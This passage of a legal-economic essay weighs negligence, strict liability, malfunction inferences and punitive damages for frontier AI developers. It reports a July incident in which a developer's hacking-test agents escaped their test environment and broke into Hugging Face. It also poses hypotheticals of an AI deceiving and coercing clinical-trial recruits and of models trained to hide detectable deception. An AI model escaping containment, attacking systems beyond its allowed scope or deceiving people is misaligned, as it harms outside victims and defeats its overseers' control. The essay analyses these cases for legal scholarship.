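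English courts have kept Blackburn's rule tied to land and have narrowed it, though his words seem to fit an AI agent that escapes from a test environment. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), solvent from a tannery seeped into a borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. Ten years later, in *Transco v Stockport*, the Lords required an exceptional danger and ruled out claims for personal injury. Someone injured by an AI system in England will almost certainly have to rely on negligence or a statute.

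American courts took the idea further. The American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, in section 520, published in 1977, tells judges to weigh six factors:

- whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm to people, land or movable property
- whether that harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- whether the place is unsuitable for it
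- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

An 1822 New York ballooning case, *Guille v. Swan*, illustrates the factors, although it is much older than the list. A balloonist came down in a vegetable garden, and the crowd that rushed in after him trampled the plants. The court made him pay for all the damage. Ballooning was rare and dangerous, even a careful balloonist could not steer, New York was a poor place to land, and the public gained little from the flight.

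Section 20 of the institute's third restatement, published in 2010, reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A common activity is therefore always exempt from strict liability under this test, whereas the older test lets a judge decide that great danger outweighs how common the activity is. Most courts still apply the older test (Henson, 2024, *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*).

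### The leaking tank car

The best-known modern case is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*. In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a chemical company, loaded 20,000 gallons of flammable, toxic acrylonitrile into a railroad tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a rail yard near Chicago, and the authorities evacuated about 3,000 people. The railroad that ran the yard had to spend $981,000 on decontamination and sued American Cyanamid. The trial judge held the company strictly liable.

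The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed that decision in 1990. Judge Posner began with the factor about care. He argued that negligence is the normal rule and works well enough when care can prevent the accident. Acrylonitrile does not corrode steel. The car leaked because someone had failed to maintain or inspect it properly, and the threat of a negligence suit gives companies a good reason to inspect tank cars. Posner also doubted that trains could avoid cities, since the main lines meet there and a detour might be longer and use worse track. Acrylonitrile was only the 53rd most hazardous chemical on a list of 125 that railroads commonly carried, so the trial judge's reasoning would also have applied to at least the 52 ranked above it.

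Posner explained that when care cannot prevent accidents, strict liability gives a company a reason to move, change or reduce the activity. He also wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". People who call AI itself abnormally dangerous make the mistake he was correcting. The mistake is clear when they describe at length what a model could do but never identify what the developer did with it.

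Because liability depends on whether the risk exceeds a threshold, a small disagreement about the risk can decide a whole case. Suppose a judge will treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing someone despite reasonable care. (No court has named such a figure.) A careful developer would owe nothing if its risk were 1 in 1,100, but would pay for every death it caused if its risk were 1 in 900. In negligence, the same difference might justify one more precaution. But once a court finds that the risk is over the threshold, the developer pays for the harm that happened, whether the risk was 1 in 900 or 1 in 9.

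### Training, internal use and release

A court would have to apply the factors separately to training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it through an interface and releasing its weights. With an interface, the model stays on the developer's computers and customers send it requests. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run, copy and change it. The table gives a rough judgment of how strongly each factor supports strict liability for a model that can break into well-defended computers without human help.

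| Factor | Training | Internal use | Interface | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Harm likely to be great | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Uncommon activity | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Unsuitable place | Weak | Depends on internet access | Weak | Weak |
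| Dangers outweigh value | Weak | Weak | Weak | Disputed |

Training a model on computers with no outside connection endangers few strangers. Internal use is riskier because developers give models tools and real work, mostly in AI research. The possible harm depends on the model's abilities. A model that can only summarize contracts would not meet the test for liability without fault, whoever had access to it.

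The precautions a developer can take depend most clearly on whether it offers the model through an interface or publishes the weights. Through an interface, it can watch for attacks, block accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, and users can strip out the safeguards. The only effective precautions are therefore to weaken the dangerous ability before release or to keep the weights private.

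Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so training is uncommon, as blasting is. But under the third restatement's commentary, the number of companies is not enough to decide whether an activity is common. One company may run all the power lines in a town, yet power lines are in common usage because they are everywhere and most people depend on them. A court could easily take the same view of a popular chatbot. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken the argument for strict liability even if each model stayed just as dangerous. Henson would drop the common-usage factor for AI. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 2018 that the law should not limit strict liability to uncommon activities, because common ones can also carry a large risk even when everyone is careful.

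Henson would also drop the factor about place, because software has no obvious location. The nearest equivalent may be what an agent can reach. Testing a model's hacking skills on a computer that can reach the internet is a little like blasting next to an apartment building instead of in a quarry.

Few judges would find that a leading chatbot's dangers outweigh its value. The balance is closest for published weights, which help attackers but also help independent researchers and people defending computer systems. If someone expects AI to have enormous effects, this factor does not clearly favor either side, because both the expected dangers and the expected value are larger. The Third Restatement's test leaves out both place and value.

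### Misuse by strangers

Releasing weights scores highest on danger, but most of the harm would come from strangers who misuse the model, and courts rarely hold a seller strictly liable for what buyers do. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a handgun case, Oregon's highest court held that strict liability requires the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than result from improper use. Posner likewise wrote in the tank car case that a manufacturer does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity just because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands.

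Courts can be harsher on companies that store something dangerous. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide a theft, and Alaska's highest court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable. If a court treated weights like explosives, a developer that guarded them carefully but lost them to thieves could face strict liability, while one that released them to everyone might not, which would reward the riskier choice.

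Ramakrishnan gives two examples in which strict liability for misuse would be hard to defend. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Or a university might carelessly retrain a good model to diagnose rare diseases, and the retrained model might misdiagnose a patient. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay in either case. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot foresee all its possible uses, which makes the risk hard to insure.

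Supporters of strict liability can respond by limiting it to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, so that it wouldn't cover teaching programming. Ramakrishnan replies that courts would struggle to draw the line. An ability to attack a power grid without help might count, but it is unclear whether an ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or even in simple code, should. In his view, these abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do, and negligence law already takes that into account. This is a serious problem for judges deciding case by case, but less so for a legislature, which can name particular abilities in advance and accept that some borderline cases will be decided badly.

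### Losses that are only financial

Section 519 of the second restatement states the rule that section 520 explains. The rule covers harm to people, land and movable property, while the third restatement covers only physical harm. A model that copies private code and leaves the original in place probably causes neither kind of harm. Porcaro hopes that courts will extend the doctrine, especially when an attack on a computer leads to physical harm, as it could in a hospital.

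The victim of an intrusion might argue that the computers it had to rebuild were damaged property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass to chattels because they neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. A company that had to take machines out of service because of an intrusion would have a stronger claim, but it would usually recover only the cost of the machines.

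Negligence law has a similar limit on recovering purely financial losses, but courts have made more exceptions to it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that data breaches have become a notable exception. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may therefore recover more under negligence than under strict liability, even though strict liability sounds tougher on developers.

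### The case for strict liability

If a neighbor's pet tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbor must pay however strong the cage was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes the same rule for frontier developers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers will take too many risks unless they have to pay for the harm, because they profit from their models while strangers bear part of the risk.

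Weil also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since they don't have to work out what reasonable care would have been in a technical field. Porcaro likewise argues that it spares judges and juries from having to interpret cutting-edge research. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that has drafted a model bill, adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. Plaintiffs can demand documents during a lawsuit, but many people cannot afford to get that far.

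Weil's best argument is that strict liability rewards developers for discovering new precautions. Suppose that $5 million of research has a 20% chance of finding a way to prevent $100 million of harm. A developer that must pay for all harm does the research because it expects to save $20 million. If it had to pay only for harm caused by carelessness, it may expect to save nothing, because a court would not usually blame it for lacking a precaution that nobody had invented. Negligence law does require some research, as asbestos manufacturers were told in *Borel*, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a particular project was worth starting.

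Henson argues that developers often cannot foresee what their models will do, which makes negligence hard to prove. Her main example is software that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs and used those costs as a measure of need. Black patients had historically received less care and so cost less, and the software passed over many of them in favor of healthier white patients. When researchers reported this, the manufacturer confirmed it in data on 3.7 million patients. A version that also predicted patients' health reduced the bias by 84%.

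Henson treats the 16% of the bias that remained as a risk that care could not remove, and estimates that it could harm almost four million Black patients. She gets this figure by taking 16% of all the Black patients she thinks the software assesses, but this confuses the share of the bias that remained with the share of patients it harmed. The example also suits negligence better than she allows, because one change to what the software predicted removed most of the bias, and checking its results by race before selling it could have revealed the bias earlier.

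In 1972, the law professor George Fletcher made a moral argument for strict liability that does not depend on incentives. He argued that people should pay for harm from risks they impose on others who do not impose similar risks on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so it is fair for each to pay only for harm caused by carelessness. But the pilot of a small plane endangers people in the houses below, who pose no similar danger to the pilot, so the pilot should pay for any damage on the ground even without proof of fault.

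A frontier developer that tests a hacking model is more like the pilot than the driver, because ordinary companies do not expose it to a similar risk. Fletcher's argument also explains why common usage matters, because if every company runs AI agents that might damage other companies' systems, the risks become mutual and fault becomes a fairer test. But mutual risk among companies would not make it fair to endanger a retired person who uses no AI. Fletcher does not think an activity's public benefits settle who should pay, since the usefulness of a flight, even if great, does not explain why the homeowner should pay for the roof.

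### The case for keeping fault

Courts may not accept strict liability for AI. Ryan Calo predicts that they will reject it as long as they see AI as useful. His prediction fits the law's recent direction, since Choi observes that courts have retreated from strict liability in general. Product liability, for example, began as a way to compensate people regardless of fault, but most of it now depends on whether the manufacturer acted reasonably.

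Choi also questions whether strict liability encourages developers to discover precautions. It does if they can learn how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, it just penalizes releasing AI, though Choi accepts that this would still suit people who think AI is not ready for the public. This objection is weaker for frontier developers than for small companies that build on their models, because frontier developers are best placed to find out why a model misbehaves.

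Several scholars also object to a single rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) concedes that strict liability is tempting when nobody can interpret a neural network, but rejects extending it from activities such as using dynamite and taming lions to every AI harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used and the kind of harm.

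In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. The developer of an AI financial adviser, for example, should not have to pay whenever a client loses money, because the remaining risk is that the whole market falls, which the developer can neither prevent nor insure. The same questions could favor strict liability for an AI system that drives a delivery van, since its maker can improve the software and insurers already know how to price the risk of road accidents.

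Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability mainly on the basis of external benefits. He also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when an accident could bankrupt them. But his preference for negligence would be much harder to defend if negligence could not cover a developer's most important decision, which is whether to build or release a model at all.

### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

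Economists usually say that negligence law controls how carefully people act but not their activity level, which is how much of a risky activity they do, if any. Suppose a truck driver takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call a careful driver negligent for taking that route. If he had to pay for every accident he caused, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth the added risk.

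In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies this to frontier AI. He argues that some failures come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. When a model fails this way, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Weil thinks the developer's real choice was to create the danger, and that only strict liability makes the developer pay for it.

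Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. Handing a loaded gun to a child could be described as lending guns too often or as lending one carelessly, and courts do not need to decide which. Even if release counts as an activity, courts can find it negligent to carry on an activity that is too dangerous. Pennsylvania's highest court took that view of selling a drug in *Lance v. Wyeth*. According to the second restatement's commentary on abnormally dangerous activities, carrying one on may be negligent if its value does not justify its risk.

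He explains the truck driver's case by social custom. People accept one another's unnecessary driving, and judges follow that custom. People have not accepted the release of AI systems that might do serious harm for reasons nobody understands. A jury would probably react badly to a company that released a model it knew it could not control, and might award punitive damages. This may be why he found no developer that had cited its lack of control as a defense.

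He is right that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model, but less reliably than he suggests. The Third Restatement, which he cites, allows judges to rule that a manufacturer owes no duty when a plaintiff claims that making the product was negligent. If the judge allows the claim, the plaintiff must still show that the model's risks outweighed its benefits. For a popular model, that means persuading a jury that the public would have been better off without it, which reopens the dispute about the size of AI's impact.

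Weil has the stronger argument on how much of an activity a developer should do. A developer might run 100 hacking tests a year with every reasonable precaution, and each test might still carry $50,000 of expected harm to strangers. The first few would teach the developer a great deal, but the last ones would be worth only $30,000 each to it and nothing to anyone else. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm, so it would stop running tests that cost it more than they were worth. Under negligence, a plaintiff would have to prove at which test the developer should have stopped. That is much harder for a jury to decide than whether a model was too dangerous to release.

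### Benefits that developers cannot collect

Keith Hylton, a law professor, argued in 2008 that the choice between negligence and strict liability should depend on an activity's external benefits as well as its external costs. Suppose that a new model earns its developer $10 million and brings other people $40 million of benefits, such as safer software. It also causes $20 million of harm to strangers, even though the developer takes reasonable care. Society is $30 million better off with the model. Under negligence, the developer would not have to pay for the harm, so it would release the model and earn $10 million. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the full $20 million and would lose $10 million overall, so it would keep the model off the market.

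Shavell and Weil accept that the benefits matter but think the government should pay for them directly. If the government gave the developer $40 million for the benefits and courts charged the developer $20 million for the harm, the developer would release the model and the victims would receive compensation. Weil regards excusing developers from liability as a badly aimed subsidy because it gives the most help to those whose models do the most harm. He notes that Congress already spends billions on grants and other support for AI.

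Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses, or that Congress would pay it. His more fundamental objection is that a subsidy for building AI does not change what a developer gains or loses when its model answers a particular kind of question.

Suppose people ask a model a million questions about safe doses of a common painkiller. The answers are worth $5 million to them and bring the developer an extra $100,000. A few people use the answers to hurt themselves, causing $1 million of harm. If the developer must pay for that harm, refusing to answer leaves it $900,000 better off. A government grant of $1 billion would not change this incentive, because the developer receives it whether the model answers or refuses. Only a payment for each useful answer would correct the incentive, and some agency would have to decide what every kind of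 answer was worth.

Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if giving the answers was unreasonable. On these figures it was reasonable, so the developer has no legal reason to make the model refuse. Ramakrishnan concedes that in practice juries make mistakes and even a successful defense is expensive. But judges can dismiss weak claims early.

This objection is strongest against strict liability for everything a model does. Weil points out that developers can often reduce a risk without giving up much of the benefit. A model could answer questions about doses while checking for signs that the user is suicidal. Customers who tire of refusals may also move to a competitor, so developers already have some reason to keep their models helpful. A rule that covered only injuries to strangers from a few very dangerous abilities would not affect most questions about painkillers.

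The objection is harder to answer for abilities useful in both attack and defense. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair them or help a criminal exploit them. The developer would pay for the criminal's attack but receive nothing from the hospital's patients, who benefit from the repair. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports a related worry that the rule could curtail open-source AI. A company that gives its weights away collects little of their value, so it would have little income to pay damages.

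Vaccines offer some evidence of how liability affects a product with large external benefits, since a vaccinated child also protects other children. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine lawsuits over it between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits and created a fund to compensate injured children, financed by a tax on each dose. Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, found that research flourished afterward, new vaccines appeared and prices partly stabilized.

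The vaccine market shows that liability can drive away a valuable product, but it is weaker evidence against strict liability specifically. The lawsuits included claims of careless design and inadequate warnings, and later research cast doubt on many of the brain injuries that parents had blamed on the vaccine. Mistaken claims like these can threaten a company under negligence too. Congress also let injured children receive compensation without proving fault, through a fund that moved the cost from manufacturers to everyone who bought vaccines. This is closer to Shavell and Weil's combination of compensation and public support than to ordinary negligence. Such a fund would be harder to design for AI because the injuries would be much more varied.

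### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise that keeps the requirement of fault but makes it easier to prove. If a model has plainly malfunctioned, the jury could infer that the developer was negligent without other evidence. Courts have long allowed such inferences under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the court held that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

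Ramakrishnan defines a malfunction as behavior that closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, or that clearly violates what people can legitimately expect. A chatbot malfunctions if it urges a suicidal user to go ahead, but not if it discusses suicide methods with a lawyer who says he is researching AI liability, even if the lawyer later kills himself. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents a test result, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

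The plaintiff would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the injury, and the developer could try to show that it had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful or lose the case. Either version would save victims money and help them negotiate better settlements. The EU's new product liability directive similarly presumes that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, though the manufacturer can offer evidence to the contrary.

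A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when care does more to prevent malfunctions. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and a careless developer's agent breaks into an outside computer once in every 50 tests. If a careful developer's agent does so once in 1,000 tests, there is about a 95% chance that a developer whose agent breaks in was careless. If a careful developer's agent does so once in 60 tests, the chance is only about 55%. The inference is therefore least reliable for dangers that care can hardly reduce, which are also the dangers for which strict liability makes most sense.

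Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that a malfunction rule could turn into strict liability for every imperfect safety feature. An ordinary safety device can meet its specification and still fail to prevent an injury. But an AI safety feature often has a goal such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax". The warning concerns product liability, where a malfunction can establish liability without a finding of fault. Ramakrishnan's version is safer for developers because they can answer the inference of fault with evidence of good testing, though some juries may treat any serious malfunction as proof of carelessness.

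The inference also has a drawback for the public, because plaintiffs who can rely on the malfunction have less reason to search a company's records. When plaintiffs must prove carelessness, what they find in those records can warn regulators and embarrass the company into changing its ways. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making victims' cases harder. He also points out that plaintiffs will keep investigating because evidence of bad conduct can bring larger awards.

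### Applying the three rules to the July incident

Under ordinary negligence, Hugging Face would have to show what OpenAI should have done differently. OpenAI's decision to continue the test after the June alert is good evidence of carelessness. The harder problem would be that most of the losses were financial, though the exception for data breaches that Choi describes might help. The nonprofit that sued over the incident relies on a statute, but it also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

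A malfunction inference would let Hugging Face start its case with the break-in itself. A human employee who did what the agents did could face criminal charges. OpenAI might answer that the models had not malfunctioned, since it had told them to carry out cyberattacks and had removed the filters that would have blocked the attacks. But the models attacked the wrong target, and the test environment failed to contain them. As with the flour barrel, the accident itself suggests carelessness, because an agent does not normally leave a properly sealed environment. The inference would help Hugging Face less than most victims, because the evidence of carelessness is already strong, and it would not help with the financial losses.

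To apply strict liability, a court would have to define the activity as something like testing a frontier model's hacking skills with its safeguards off, which is certainly uncommon. Hugging Face would then have to show that the activity carries a high risk of physical harm, perhaps by pointing to the hospitals that such agents could reach, and that its own losses were of a kind the rule covers. Its biggest obstacle would be Posner's question of whether care could have prevented the harm. The July incident looks much like the tank car leak, since better isolation or a pause after the alert would probably have prevented it.

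If OpenAI argued that no reasonable precaution could have stopped the agents, it might defeat a negligence claim, but it would also give the best argument for applying strict liability to such tests. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from AI agents. A court would have to face that question if a developer's agents broke into a hospital even though the developer had isolated its test properly, watched it closely and stopped it at the first alarm.

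## Setting damages when the harm could exceed the developer's assets

A developer can pay damages only up to what it owns. If it is worth $5 billion, it loses $5 billion in a $200 billion catastrophe and the same $5 billion in a $5 trillion one. Once the believed size of the harm exceeds the developer's assets, any further increase doesn't change what it expects to lose, so it has no financial reason to be more careful about the worst disasters than about those just large enough to bankrupt it.

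### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one. Such a person may take too little care, and may also take up an activity too dangerous to be worth doing. Shavell imagines an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

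A company that wants to keep its average costs low chooses its level of care to minimize

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, y is the company's assets and h is the harm. Society would be better off if the company minimized x + p(x) × h. The two differ whenever the harm is larger than the assets.

Ramakrishnan's example of three safety regimes shows how much a developer's limited assets can matter. The possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion, but the developer is worth $5 billion. The Hand formula required the comprehensive regime. The table shows the developer's average costs under strict liability.

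| Regime | Cost of regime | Average damages paid | Developer's total | Total including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everyone else.

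Strict liability can work here even if a developer has less than $200 billion. On these figures, it would choose the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion. Google's parent company is worth far more than that, so the problem mostly concerns smaller developers and larger catastrophes. But a company's stock market value overstates what victims could collect, because the shares would collapse after a catastrophe. A company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

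### Whether negligence preserves the incentive

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when damages could bankrupt the developer, because a careful developer may owe nothing. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more dangerous one, which is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it chooses the more dangerous release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer acted reasonably. If the developer has $900 billion and the safer release makes a favorable verdict ten percentage points more likely, that release saves it $900 million on average. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers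 can use this argument with its executives, but have no similar argument under strict liability.

The three regimes support only part of his case. Suppose courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care and always clear a developer that adopts it. The advanced regime then costs the $5 billion developer $50 million, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic regime and its associated damages. The developer therefore adopts the advanced regime, which it would not have done under strict liability.

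Suppose that courts follow the Hand formula and require the comprehensive regime. Complying would cost the developer $200 million, even if it always protected the developer from liability. Taking no precautions and losing every lawsuit would cost only $100 million on average, and the basic regime would cost even less. Negligence therefore gives this developer too small an incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, although Ramakrishnan writes that it gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes. The developer would need more than $30 billion in assets before negligence made the comprehensive regime worthwhile, which is not much less than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability.

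A court could therefore get less care from this developer by setting a higher standard. If the court requires the advanced regime, the developer adopts it, but if the court requires the comprehensive one, the developer adopts only the basic regime. Judges do not usually lower the standard of care for defendants with less money, and doing so openly would give developers a reason to stay small.

Uncertain verdicts weaken the incentive further. The advanced regime is still the cheapest choice only if juries clear developers that adopt it more than 60% of the time. If victims also fail to prove negligence against one in five developers that used the basic regime, that regime costs $50 million on average, and the advanced regime saves nothing even if juries always clear those who adopt it. The incentive depends on how much better a careful developer does in court than a careless one, and frontier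 AI has few settled norms to help a jury tell them apart.

Economists disagree about whether the prospect of bankruptcy weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell found that it does, while Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute that this is usually so. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care when precautions require money rather than effort. Victims can't collect money already spent on safety, so safety is a little cheaper for a company facing ruin. This effect is very small when catastrophes are rare. A developer that spends $200 million on the comprehensive regime has $200 million less to lose, but at a 0.1% risk, that lowers its expected loss by only $200,000.

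### Charging for the catastrophe that was risked

Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, includes his proposal to use punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability for a disaster that could have happened. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The case reveals that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and its developer could not have been sure that the harm from this would be so limited.

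Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to this plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages for, meaning the probability of each such disaster times its cost, added together. It is the figure a reasonable person with the developer's information would have reached when the developer trained or released the system.
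- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect compensation.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries in CT.

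Suppose a court decides that the clinical trial system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster, so N is $200 million. The expected ordinary harm, CT, is $40 million, and one deceived patient's compensation is $2 million, or 5% of CT. The deception is closely related to the larger danger, so its EP is 1, twice the average of 0.5. The patient's punitive award is $200 million × 5% × 2, or $20 million. A patient who suffered the same $2 million injury from a simple dosing error, with an EP of 0.1, would receive only $2 million in punitive damages.

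The award is proportional to the court's estimate of the danger. The next table shows the deceived patient's award if that estimate is ten times higher or lower.

| Estimated chance of disaster | N | Punitive award | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | $200 million | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200 million | $20 million | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $20 million | $2 million | 1 to 1 |

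When damages scale with the estimated risk, people who disagree tenfold about the risk also disagree tenfold about every award. Under the Hand formula, they could still agree that developers should take the cheaper precautions.

The formula is also ambiguous about CT. Weil defines it as the harm expected in advance but suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. Suppose there was a 10% chance of $400 million in injuries, which is $40 million on average, and the injuries happened. If the court uses the expected $40 million, the victims' punitive awards add up to $2 billion. The developer faced only a 10% chance of paying them, so its expected payment was $200 million, which matches N, as Weil intends. If the court uses the actual $400 million, the awards add up to $200 million, and the developer's expected payment was only $20 million. For rare accidents,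 CT therefore has to be the expected harm.

The awards could also bankrupt the developer. In his AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a million people and a 1 in 1 million risk of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion, so N is about $81 billion, nearly all of it from the extinction estimate, which is the hardest to check. Most developers could not pay that, and Weil says insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion, so these developers would again be judgment-proof.

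Courts base damages for a death mainly on what the survivors have lost. Weil points out that, if this rule were applied literally, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because there would be no survivors. He doubts that courts would be so literal, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

### Recklessness and the Constitution

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that took every known precaution before releasing a slightly dangerous model would not usually owe them. Weil replies that the economic reason for punitive damages is to deter risks that ordinary damages are too low to deter, whether or not there was malice. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument in 1998 about defendants who often escape liability. They argued that if only one victim in four can successfully sue, each award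 should be four times the harm. Courts did not adopt their rule, and Weil thinks courts are unlikely to adopt his. State legislatures could, though he concedes that statutes reforming tort law almost always make suing harder.

The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages under the Constitution's due process guarantee. Zubrzycki (2020) divides these rules into limits on the size of punitive damages and limits on their purposes. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that his new car had been repainted before he bought it. He won $4,000 in compensation and, after the state's highest court halved the jury's figure, $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the punitive award grossly excessive and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the fines for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003),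 it rejected a punitive award of $145 million where compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

At the middle estimate of risk, the deceived patient's award already slightly exceeds the nine-to-one limit. At the highest estimate, the limit would defeat most of Weil's purpose, because $40 million in total compensation would allow at most $360 million in punitive damages, less than a fifth of the $2 billion he wants the developer to expect to pay.

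*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is the more serious obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, although it may consider the danger to them when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. A court may count harm that could have happened, but only harm to the plaintiff, and almost all of N is danger to other people. At the regulators' figure of $13 million a life, a 1 in 100,000 chance that a disaster would kill the patient is worth $130, while Weil's formula awards $20 million.

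Weil told AXRP that a statute might satisfy the Court's concerns by warning developers in advance. That would help with *Gore*, which rested partly on the lack of fair notice, but would not remove the rule against punishing a defendant for harm to people who aren't parties to the case. The limits are not perfectly rigid, since Oregon's highest court upheld the same $79.5 million award again in 2008 and the Supreme Court let it stand. A legislature could more safely impose a civil penalty or fee paid to the state, because the rules on a jury's punitive damages would not directly apply. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes a more limited step in that direction, sending some of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

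### Hidden warnings and unreliable estimates

If small accidents bring enormous awards, developers will try to prevent small accidents, perhaps without making catastrophe any less likely. A developer could train its model never to deceive patients in ways they might notice, while leaving intact its tendency to deceive people in other ways. Weil acknowledges this danger and, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, answers that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity, the relationship that EP measures.

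That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the formula divides EP by the average, EA. Elasticity therefore affects how the money is divided among victims but not the total the developer pays. If every visible injury is only loosely related to the larger danger, EP and EA are both low, but their ratio is still 1 and the developer pays the full N.

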